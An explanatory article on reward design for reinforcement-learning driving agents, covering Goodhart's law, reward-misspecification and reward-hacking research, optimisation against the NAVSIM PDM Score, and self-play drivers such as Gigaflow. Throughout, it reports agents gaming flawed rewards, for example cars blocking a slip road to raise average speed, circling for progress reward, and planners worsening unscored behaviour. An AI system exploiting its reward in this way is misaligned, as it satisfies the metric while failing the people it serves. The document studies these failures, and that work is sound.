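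The lane-centre factor rewards a particular way of driving, even though Jaeger and colleagues state that their reward specifies only what to do, not how to do it. They removed the hand-written driving program, which did specify how to drive, but kept the lane-centre factor because cars trained without it learned to drive while ignoring the lanes. In nuPlan they had to relax it, allowing 0.5 m of deviation without penalty, partly because cars park at the side of the road.

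They trained policies on both rewards with PPO, using two batch sizes (the number of samples per network update). The table gives the average driving score and its standard deviation across five training runs.

| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the smaller batch size, the Roach reward's step-by-step guidance helped. At the larger one, many of the Roach cars did not drive, as described earlier, while the CaRL cars improved. Larger batches also mean fewer updates from the same amount of data, which may have left the Roach cars undertrained, but the CaRL cars also had fewer updates. With each reward at its better batch size, CaRL leads by only 4 points, which is less than the variation between Roach runs.

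CaRL's larger gain came from more data. After several changes to the car's inputs and network, CaRL scored 31 with 10 million samples and 64 with 300 million, using a batch size of 16,384. Roach scored 22 with 10 million samples and older settings, so the 42-point gap between the two does not measure the effect of the reward alone. Jaeger and colleagues report no run of the Roach reward at the larger scale. A rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73, higher than CaRL.

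### Reward or optimiser?

Comparing the returns of the observed and intended behaviour separates these failures into faults of the reward and faults of the learning process.

| Observed behaviour | Behaviour with the higher return | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops behind a parked car, w above 0.83 | Stopping | Reward |
| Rally car keeps to the middle in bends | Keeping to the middle | Reward, possibly also learning |
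| Roach changes lanes only at fixed places | Following the fixed path | Reward and termination rule |
| Roach does not drive at batch size 1,024 | Driving well | Optimiser |
| CaRL scores only 21 at batch size 256 | Driving well | Optimiser |
| Roach waits at green lights | Depends on how well the car drives | Both |
| CaRL misses motorway exits | Taking the exit | Learning |

The two batch-size results are the clearest evidence of an optimiser fault, because changing the batch size improved the driving under the same reward. CaRL's missed exits have a different cause. Jaeger and colleagues stopped showing the car its planned route outside junctions so that it could choose its own lane, and it then sometimes took wrong turns. The reward does not encourage missing an exit, because the car loses progress when it does.

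Waiting at green lights is harder to classify, because the cause depends on how much of the route is left. With the 2020 formula and γ = 0.99, waiting from the moment the light turns green earns a discounted return of about 80, compared with 100 for perfect driving on a long route and 73 for the half-trained car. For most of the route, waiting is therefore a local optimum that the car can escape by learning to drive better, which fits the many runs in which it stopped waiting. Near the end, the reward itself can favour waiting. If arriving ends the episode and earns no bonus, even a perfect driver with less than about 16 seconds to go earns more by waiting at the light.

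### What multiplication costs

Multiplying reward terms also has a drawback. If any factor is 0, the whole reward is 0 however well the car does everything else, so the agent cannot learn which of its other actions were good. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep factors above 0 for faults that an untrained car cannot avoid, such as an uncomfortable ride.

*Beyond Policy Support* applies this to all its factors, none of which falls below 0.1, but several faults together can still make the reward very small. With six factors at 0.8, the car earns only 26 per cent of the full progress reward. The car also has less incentive to correct one fault when it has others. Raising a factor from 0.1 to 1 increases the reward per unit of progress from 0.1 to 1 if all the other factors are at 1, but only from 0.01 to 0.1 if one of them is also at 0.1.

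If a reward multiplies progress by positive factors, bad driving cannot score below standing still. This is useful early in training, but some behaviour should score lower than parking. *Beyond Policy Support* allows this by subtracting two penalties. It also replaces the reward for a whole 3.2-second stretch of driving with a return of −5 if the car collides or goes more than half a metre off the drivable area. However, it counts backward progress as zero instead of subtracting it, so an agent free to explore could collect reward by driving back and forth. This is less of a concern here because the policy learns from recorded driving, and penalties separate from the reward discourage it from departing far from that driving.

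A car that has already collected all its progress reward loses no reward by crashing. Scenes in nuPlan last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and Jaeger and colleagues found that cars drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. They added a constant reward for every step survived, worth 60 of the 100 available points in total. A parked car that nobody hits then earns 60, while a car that crashes halfway through both the scene and its route earns about 50. Under the original product, parking did not score higher than crashing.

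Adding terms can even work better than multiplying them. In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues tested a reward that added progress, time to collision, speed and comfort with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2, the ratios used in the simulator's own score. The policy trained on it scored 93.9 in recorded traffic and 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car, compared with 91.3 and 90.6 for the multiplied version, but it was also trained on twice as much data. A stationary car can earn up to 11/16 of the maximum under this reward. In nuPlan, the car still soon learns to drive because it starts at the recorded driver's speed and recorded traffic may run into it if it stops. In CARLA, where the car starts from rest, the same reward produced worse driving.

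A positive floor on the factors does not guarantee that a car will go round obstacles either. On InterPlan, a set of difficult driving scenarios, the planner from *Beyond Policy Support* scored 62.7 overall, the best of the five compared. But on the Nudge Around scenarios, which involve edging past an obstacle, it scored 51.8, while the best planner scored 73.0. The reward for the *Beyond Policy Support* planner includes a factor for keeping to the lane centre, which could make it less likely to move over. However, the other planners learn mainly by imitating human drivers, and *Beyond Policy Support* does not test its planner with a different reward, so the training method could equally be the cause.

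## What happens when the optimiser gets stronger?

Some of the failures described so far should disappear as training improves. For example, waiting at a green light earns a half-trained car more reward than driving on, but this stops being true once the car is skilled. CaRL's cars drove better with larger batches, and drivers trained by large-scale self-play collide fairly rarely under very simple rewards. But better-trained cars may also exploit faults in the reward that weaker ones missed, so designers may not be able to keep a rough reward function and rely on training to fix the driving.

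A single reward function can produce both effects. One example is the earlier progress reward for the 200 m road, which gives 1 for every metre the agent moves towards the goal but subtracts nothing for moving away.

| What the car has learned | Return | Result for the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| To drive 10 m and stop | 10 | Never arrives |
| To drive to the goal | 200 | Arrives after 20 seconds |
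| To circle until time runs out | 382 | Never arrives |
| To circle for 100 seconds, then drive to the goal | 518 | Arrives after 120 seconds |

Each step down the table increases the designed reward, but only the first and third help the passenger. A car might learn these behaviours in a different order. It may learn to circle first if holding the wheel at one angle is easier than steering straight.

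The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimated how common it is in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 × 14 squares. They randomly generated a true reward, which stood for the intended objective, and blended it with a second random reward to make a flawed one. Then they optimised the flawed reward with increasing strength. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This figure doesn't estimate how often an engineer's reward will fail, because engineers don't choose their reward functions at random.

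Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop in true reward geometrically. A policy's return depends on how often it takes each action in each state, and the achievable frequencies form a shape with flat sides. An optimiser that starts inside this shape can usually improve both the designed reward and the true one at once. When it reaches a side, it has to move along it, and the direction that still raises the designed reward may lower the true one. This happens to a car when it has stopped making clumsy mistakes and can only raise its designed reward by, for example, giving up comfort for progress.

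### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how stronger optimisation affects agents trained on deliberately flawed rewards. They trained agents in four environments and evaluated them with a true reward. The flaws were of three kinds: wrong weights, a wrong measure of the right concept, and too narrow a scope.

| Environment | Flaw in the designed reward | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
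|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
| COVID-19 policy | No political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
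| Riverraid (video game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Blood glucose control | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, four times abruptly. It fell in one of the four cases with wrong weights and in three of the four with a wrong measure. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that retuning weights may not fix a reward that measures the wrong thing.

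Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control and better observations in one environment each. In the traffic environment, rounding the cars' acceleration commands to finer steps left the designed reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, when the designed reward put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm under the same flaw.

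Only the traffic environment involves driving. The COVID-19 and glucose environments are not navigation tasks, and Riverraid is a plane-flying game with 18 discrete actions.

### The car that would not merge

In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The learned policy controls the acceleration of some cars. The rest follow a standard model of human driving, in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. The intended objective is short commutes with gentle acceleration, but the designed reward uses the average speed of all the cars instead of commute time.

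Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the much heavier motorway traffic kept its speed and the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer, because the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

To see why stopping can increase the reward, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway at 20 m/s and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 18 m/s, the average speed is 18 m/s. If it stays put, the average is 20 × 20/21 ≈ 19 m/s. Over a 1 km commute, merging gives everyone a trip of 56 seconds. If the car waits for 10 minutes, the other 20 take 50 seconds each, but the average trip across all 21 cars is at least 76 seconds. A stopped car lowers the total speed only by the speed it would have had, but it can add unlimited time to the total commute.

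The designed reward is at fault because it gives stopping the higher return. The small networks behaved well because they hadn't found this higher-return policy. Pan and colleagues do not explain why the small networks missed such a simple manoeuvre.

Checking whether a reward correlates with the true one does not reliably reveal a flaw. Pan and colleagues tested this correlation in four cases. It was negative in the merging task but positive in the other three, including some where the true reward fell. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted small network. In the merging task, the detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one between 53 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

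In Riverraid, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, which they meant as a flawed measure of the game score, turned out to work well. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. (Some agents also found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.)

### Can a reward be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out such failures in advance. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, raising the return under one function can never lower the return under the other.

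This condition is very strict. Suppose the designed reward on the 200 m road penalises driving half a metre off centre, which passengers hardly notice. The first three rows of the table below show the returns that three simple behaviours might then have, and the last column shows their assumed value to the passenger.

| Behaviour | Designed return | Value to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on the centre line | 200 | 200 |
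| Drives half a metre off centre | 100 | 190 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Drives on the centre line on 3 trips in 4, otherwise stays parked | 150 | 150 |

The two columns rank the first three behaviours in the same order. But a car that randomly skips a quarter of its trips has a higher designed return than one that always arrives slightly off centre, even though the passenger would prefer the second car.

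Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is nearly universal. In any environment with finitely many states and actions where policies may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A potential-based bonus meets the first condition. A change that meets neither condition, however small, reverses the order of at least one pair of policies.

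The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as the best one under the designed reward, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. For any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable substitute that isn't just a copy of it or a constant. In the table, the designed reward is unhackable if the car can choose only among the first three behaviours. But this result doesn't guarantee that the reward a designer has written is unhackable. Some infinite sets of policies also allow unhackable substitutes, but the paper gives no general rule for identifying those sets.

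A real car's position, speed and steering angle are continuous, so the theorem does not directly cover it, but the example of the car that skips trips works in a continuous environment too. The more important limit is that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. An optimiser that starts with the off-centre car might pass through the one that skips trips, but if it reaches the highest return, it ends with the car that drives on the centre line, which is also best for the passenger. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it counts disagreements about policies that training would never find.

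*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what an engineer would worry about. The designed reward must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when optimising the designed reward produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the reward with w = 1 causes no hacking on an empty road, but it could in the parked-car example, where stopping maximises the designed reward while a typical driver would go round.

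### Training on a benchmark score

Many recent driving models first learn to imitate recorded human driving and then improve through reinforcement learning. The reward for the second stage is often the PDM Score (Predictive Driver Model Score), which a benchmark called NAVSIM uses to evaluate them. NAVSIM contains recorded city scenes. In each one, the model plans the next four seconds of driving, and a simulator moves the car along the plan. The score lies between 0 and 1:

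PDM Score = no at-fault collision × drivable-area compliance × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12

A car scores 0 if it has an at-fault collision with a moving vehicle or leaves the drivable area, and at most half the score if it hits a stationary object. *DriveFuture* (2026) explains that progress is a fraction of the distance that a rule-based planner judges safe. Comfort is 1 if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning all stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

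Under these weights, losing the whole comfort score takes 2 off the sum in brackets, and gaining 0.4 in progress adds it back (5 × 0.4 = 2). With a perfect time-to-collision score, a comfortable plan with progress of 0.5 therefore scores 0.79, the same as an uncomfortable plan with progress of 0.9.

A car can also take large risks and still score well on average. In a scene where the reference planner moves forward, a car that stays put safely and comfortably scores 7/12, or 0.58. A perfect drive scores 1, and a crash into a moving vehicle scores 0. A car that otherwise drives perfectly therefore scores higher on average than one that stays put, even if it crashes in 41 per cent of these four-second scenes. For a car that already drives well, raising progress from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the average score even if it adds a collision risk of up to 4 per cent. Multiplying by a collision term ensures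 that a crash scores lower than staying put, but it doesn't make the car as cautious as people would want.

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that human drivers average 94.8 out of 100, with full or nearly full marks for everything except progress, where they get 87.5. A model can therefore beat them by a noticeable margin only by driving farther in four seconds. The rule-based planner gets 89.9 for progress, but only 86.9 for time to collision and 89.1 overall.

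Some designers limit how far optimisation can move a model away from human driving. *AdaThinkDrive* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the PDM Score to a reward for ending near the point the human driver reached. The endpoint reward is 1 within 2 m of that point and falls in steps to 0 at 15 m. *FactorDrive* (2026) also adds a reward for staying close to the recorded path.

### What improved and what got worse

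When a benchmark score is also the training reward, a higher score is no longer independent evidence of better driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures other aspects of driving before and after optimisation. It evaluates released models on 12,146 NAVSIM scenes without retraining. ReCogDrive (in two sizes), Qwen-Drive, NoRD and DiffusionDrive are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. GTRS-Dense learns to predict reward scores, and TOAD searches for higher-scoring plans while the car drives.

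In the table, lane keeping means staying within about half a metre of the lane centre except for short periods, and direction means not driving against traffic. Jitter measures how unevenly the planned heading changes.

| Planner | PDM Score | Lane keeping | Direction | Jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
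| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

The statistical evidence is weak for the changes in TOAD's score, Qwen-Drive's direction and GTRS-Dense's jitter. Most of the other results fit Goodhart's law, since the score rose while unscored behaviour got worse. NoRD is the main exception, because it improved on all four measures. It started with the lowest score, so it had more clumsy failures to remove.

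The fall in lane keeping is not necessarily bad. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human drivers pass this test only about 87 per cent of the time, and some departures from the lane centre are good driving. Driving against traffic is harder to defend, but the PDM Score gives it no weight. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with 42 pairs of plans that had the same speeds but different sideways positions. One plan in each pair followed its lane, while the other went an average of 8.8 m the wrong way. Their average scores differed by only 0.00002. Multiplying the score by direction compliance would have lowered the wrong-way plans' scores by about 0.8.

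TOAD gives the most direct evidence about optimisation strength, because its network stays the same while the number of search rounds varies. On a set of difficult scenes, one round raised the PDM Score of the plan with the highest predicted score by 0.008 and lowered its direction compliance from 0.94 to 0.91. Later rounds changed little. The plan TOAD drives can differ from this one because its search also penalises discomfort and straying too far. After ten rounds, the plans it chose had a direction compliance of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the plans with the highest predicted scores. Compliance rose slightly in another version of TOAD that includes direction in the search target.

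The comfort term has a different weakness. It rarely lowers a car's score, even though a car can in theory trade comfort for progress. Zhu and colleagues found that only 0.14 per cent of evaluations failed the comfort test. The scorer measures the car's motion after the simulator's controller has approximately followed the plan and smoothed it. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

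Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's plans, which removed at least 70 per cent of the jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01. The reward therefore gives the optimiser almost no reason either to produce jitter or to avoid it.

### When the car has to keep replanning

A four-second plan does not show whether a model can drive continuously. Zhu and colleagues therefore had five of the planners make a new plan every half second in 288 scenes. They chose these scenes because another planner had failed in similar ones. They ran each scene both with tracking, where the controller followed the plan using a simple vehicle model, and with playback, where the car moved exactly as planned.

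| Planner | PDM Score with tracking | PDM Score with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Optimisation helped all five planners when tracking was used, but made three of them much worse when playback was used. With playback, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 to 111 after reinforcement learning, whereas with tracking it fell from 66 to 27.

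Qwen-Drive's failures came from repeated replanning. Most of its plans included slowing down, but each new plan tended to start at a higher speed than the previous one had specified. In one scene, the car accelerated from 5 to 17 m/s in four seconds and left the road. When the car followed its first plan for the whole four seconds, switching between tracking and playback made almost no difference to the score. Qwen-Drive's reward already included a term for staying near the human driver's path, so that kind of term was not enough to prevent the problem.

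Playback is not a realistic test, because no vehicle follows every plan exactly. Zhu and colleagues accept that needing a controller is not a flaw in a planner that works well with one. The reversal shows that training can make a planner dependent on the system that executes its plans, but not that the planner would drive worse on a real road. Zhu and colleagues did not identify which part of the motion caused the reversal, or test whether NoRD's restricted choice of plans and TOAD's penalties protected them from it.

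### A broader score

NAVSIM's second version uses an extended score, which adds some of the missing terms. As Lian and colleagues give it, the score multiplies four terms (collisions, drivable area, direction and traffic lights) by a weighted average:

(5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort)/16

History comfort applies the comfort test to the recorded past and simulated future together. Extended comfort compares the motion from consecutive plans and penalises a car whose plans keep changing. A filter removes penalties for faults that the human driver also committed in the same scene.

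When Zhu and colleagues rescored the original plans with a single-stage version of this score, ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive kept about half or more of their gains. DiffusionDrive's gain shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, which was indistinguishable from zero. Zhu and colleagues then ran the full test on ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD. This test starts with 450 recorded scenes, then adds 5,462 synthetic ones in which the car begins somewhere it did not actually go. Scores changed by −0.008 for both sizes of ReCogDrive and by +0.003 for Qwen-Drive, all indistinguishable from zero. NoRD improved from 0.178 to 0.257.

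In the recorded scenes, the three planners without a clear gain stayed on the road more often after reinforcement learning but scored much lower on extended comfort. ReCogDrive-2B's drivable-area compliance rose from 0.827 to 0.907, while its extended comfort fell from 0.764 to 0.329. The training removed some serious failures but introduced a fault that its reward did not measure.

Optimising a score can also correct human mistakes. Lian and colleagues found recorded drivers going the wrong way or running a red light, which a model trained only to imitate might copy. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the human drivers' paths. In scenes where the human scored below 80 out of 100 on the extended score, the average rose from 50.0 to 60.8 and traffic-light compliance rose from 70.4 to 77.5, but extended comfort fell from 56.6 to 49.3. Across all the test scenes, the adjusted paths beat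 the human drivers on the original PDM Score by 0.8 points, almost entirely through extra progress. That may not be better driving if the humans had a reason to go more slowly.

### What recorded traffic leaves out

In NAVSIM, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent's car does. They don't brake when it pulls out in front of them, or make room when it signals and edges towards a gap. The score can therefore penalise a merge that would work on a real road, and it cannot measure the delay when a driver has to brake for the agent's car. The slip-road example would also look different with recorded traffic, because the motorway cars would keep their recorded speeds whether the agent's car merged or stopped.

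Zhu and colleagues ran some of their playback tests with reactive traffic, and the results changed little. Reinforcement learning lowered Qwen-Drive's score by 0.358 in reactive traffic, compared with 0.380 in recorded traffic. In these scenes, how the car executed its plans mattered more than whether other drivers responded.

Reinforcement learning raised the driving score of Plan-R1, a planner trained with a similar reward, by 0.034 in recorded traffic and 0.067 in reactive traffic, so the gain did not depend on other cars ignoring the planner. These tests used 15-second scenes from nuPlan with a tracking controller. Average peak forward and backward jerk also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ in recorded traffic and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ in reactive traffic. The reactive cars follow the same kind of driver model as the motorway cars in the merging task. They slow down for the vehicle ahead,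 but this is only a small part of how human drivers respond to one another.

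## When do hand-written rewards work?

Some of the most capable simulated drivers learned from hand-written rewards. The best evidence comes from self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. If self-play can produce a careful driver from a sum of familiar reward terms, designers may be able to manage the faults described so far with enough care and computing power.

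### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator the team built at Apple. A single neural network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. Each agent has to reach a series of points on the map.

The reward is a sum of nine terms. An agent earns reward for reaching its waypoints and final goal, for moving forward, and for following its lane and staying near the centre. It loses reward for collisions (more at high speed), leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. The last term is a small penalty for every time step in which the agent is moving, which is meant to make it more likely to wait.

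The designers also adapted the simulated world to the reward. They limited red lights in training to 10 seconds because discounting lowers the value of a goal the longer the agent waits to reach it. With γ = 0.999 and Gigaflow's steps of 0.3 seconds, a 10-second wait takes about 3 per cent off the value of a goal beyond the light, and a 60-second wait takes off 18 per cent. If the goal is worth 1 and the red-light penalty is 0.1, the car earns more by waiting at the 10-second light but by running the 60-second one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy also waits at much longer lights in benchmarks. A policy trained on long lights might have learned to run them, so the short lights in training hid a fault in the reward.

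In other respects the training was very broad. A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The reported cost is under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the full run. The eight maps contain 136 km of road, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors at random. It also varies the vehicles' size and handling, switches off some traffic lights, and makes a few drivers brake for no reason or fail to see other vehicles.

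The policy beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports driving scores of 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes in nuPlan and 187 in 44,097 scenes in Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and blamed their policy for five in Waymax and none in nuPlan, but nobody independent checked these judgements. CARLA was also not entirely new to the policy, because Gigaflow's training maps are distorted versions of CARLA's.

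In a separate test inside Gigaflow, agents drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents. This is not comparable to the United States average for human drivers, about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, because every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, and the designers had reduced the random variation in how vehicles respond.

### Choosing the weights after training

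Normally a designer fixes the weights, trains the policy and only then finds out how it drives. Gigaflow postpones the choice through reward conditioning. On the 200 m road, the method would work like this:

1. At the start of each episode, every car draws its own lane weight w at random, for example between 0 and 2.
2. The car's reward for that episode uses this w, and the car receives the number as one of its observations.
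3. Training raises the average return over all the draws. Because the network observes w, it can learn different behaviour for different values. With a car parked at the 150 m mark, passing is the better choice when w is below 0.83, so a well-trained policy passes when it observes 0.5 and stops when it observes 1.5.
4. After training, w no longer affects any reward and is only an input. The designer tries several values, watches the driving and keeps the best one.

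The designer can therefore compare many reward functions after a single training run. In self-play, the method also produces a mix of cautious and reckless drivers. An agent cannot observe the other agents' weights, so it has to be ready for both kinds. Conditioning may also help with the learner that parks. Cars with a small collision penalty have a reason to keep driving, and the network that controls the cautious cars also learns from the experience of these less cautious ones.

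*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tested whether agents behave according to their reward weights. Collision weights ranged from 0 to 1. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one of the two vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1, compared with an expected 19 per cent if the weight made no difference. The penalty for leaving the road had less effect. Vehicles with very low weights for this penalty left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 changed nothing, so the designer could adjust this behaviour less than the range of weights suggests.

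Reward conditioning can correct a badly chosen weight but not a missing term. If the reward ignores how much room a car leaves a cyclist, the designer has no weight to adjust. Reward conditioning also helps little when a term measures the wrong thing, which was the more damaging kind of flaw in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

### Driving from camera images

Gigaflow's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) argues that very few, if any, on-board sensors could supply this information. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a policy that drives from camera images.

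Rowe and colleagues first used self-play with a designed reward to train a teacher that receives exact positions. A student then learned to copy the teacher's driving from simple computer-drawn images, which show vehicles as boxes and lanes as strips. The student controlled all the vehicles during this stage, so it learned from situations its own driving had produced. Finally, they retrained the part of the student that processes images to work with real photographs.

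They used reward conditioning for both teacher and student, and afterwards chose a "careful-driver" setting. The table shows the larger terms.

| Term | Weight in training | Careful-driver setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Collision penalty | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 per m/s of speed | 3, plus 0.1 per m/s |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Red-light penalty | 0 to 1 | 1 |
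| Speeding penalty, per step | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Comfort penalty, per step and limit exceeded | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |

The careful driver has no speeding penalty, and its tolerance for crashes is high. At 10 m/s, it loses 4 for a collision and earns 1 for reaching the goal. If we ignore the smaller terms and assume that the collision penalty applies once, driving and staying parked score the same when p − 4(1 − p) = 0, where p is the probability of reaching the goal rather than crashing. This gives p = 0.8, or a crash on one trip in five. The trained policy can still be much safer than that, as with the earlier self-play drivers.

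The teacher trained for 25 billion steps, or about 240 years of driving, in 335,000 scenes from nuPlan. That is one-fortieth of Gigaflow's total. Rowe and colleagues then tested the student in HUGSIM, which reconstructs recorded streets as photorealistic scenes, and on the second version of NAVSIM. The student scored 38.5 on HUGSIM's combined measure of route completion, safety and comfort, while the same network trained on human driving scored 35.7. On NAVSIM, the student scored 50.1 and the network trained on human driving scored 48.3. Another version, trained on human driving plus extra simulated data, scored 54.7 on NAVSIM.

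These results reflect a benchmark score as well as the reward, because the student proposes 64 paths and chooses the one with the highest predicted PDM Score. A simpler student without this step still beat its human-trained counterpart, by 33.2 to 20.7 in HUGSIM and 29.5 to 25.5 on NAVSIM.

In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the main student scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the human-trained network. Rowe and colleagues found that the human-trained network drove fast enough to get away from these cars, while their student yielded and often got stuck. The higher score did not reflect safer driving, since across all the scenes the human-trained network was moving at 5.27 m/s on average when it collided, compared with 1.95 m/s for the student.

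### Races and a short road

Earlier successes came from tasks where success is easier to measure. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, which learned to race in the video game. It earned reward for progress around the course and for gaining on opponents, and lost reward for leaving the course, hitting walls and colliding with other cars. A team of four Sophy cars lost to four leading human players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and beat them by 104 to 52 that October.

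Fair driving was harder to specify than speed. Racing drivers may fight for position but not push each other off the track, and human stewards decide who is to blame. Wurman and colleagues could not write a precise rule for those judgements. They penalised Sophy for any collision, whoever caused it, and added penalties for contact that stewards would probably consider unacceptable.

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* assigns blame for collisions by a rule that penalises only the vehicle behind, or both vehicles if neither is clearly behind. This made training more stable, but a driver who hits a car that has just cut in front counts as the one at fault.

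In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. Swift earned reward for getting closer to the next gate and for keeping it in view of the camera, and lost reward for jerky commands and crashes. Moving away from the gate cancelled the earlier gain, and the gates had to be passed in order, so flying in circles earned nothing.

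A race has a winner, so the designer has an objective that is close to measurable. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* points out that most successes of self-play have come in games where one player's gain is another's loss. Ordinary driving is different because all the drivers can arrive safely or all can get stuck.

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) at the company Wayve used a simple reward to train a real car to follow a lane on a 250 m stretch of road, using images from one camera. The car earned reward for forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the undiscounted return was the distance the car covered before a person intervened. The car learned to follow the lane in a handful of episodes.

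This reward needs no collision or lane weight, because the safety driver's judgement replaces both. However, a person must be present for every failure, and on a road with junctions a car could increase its return by avoiding difficult turns.

### What the successes have in common

Four features might explain why these rewards worked. The last row of the table is a less successful attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach.

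| System | Objective close to the metric? | World | Broad training conditions? | Weights chosen afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Drive in a Day* | Yes | One road | No | No |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | Yes, except for conduct | Three tracks | Partly | No |
| Swift | Yes | One track | No | No |
| Gigaflow | Partly | Eight distorted maps | Yes | Yes |
| Rowe and colleagues | Partly | 335,000 recorded scenes | Yes | Yes |
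| *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* | Partly | One city | Yes | Yes |

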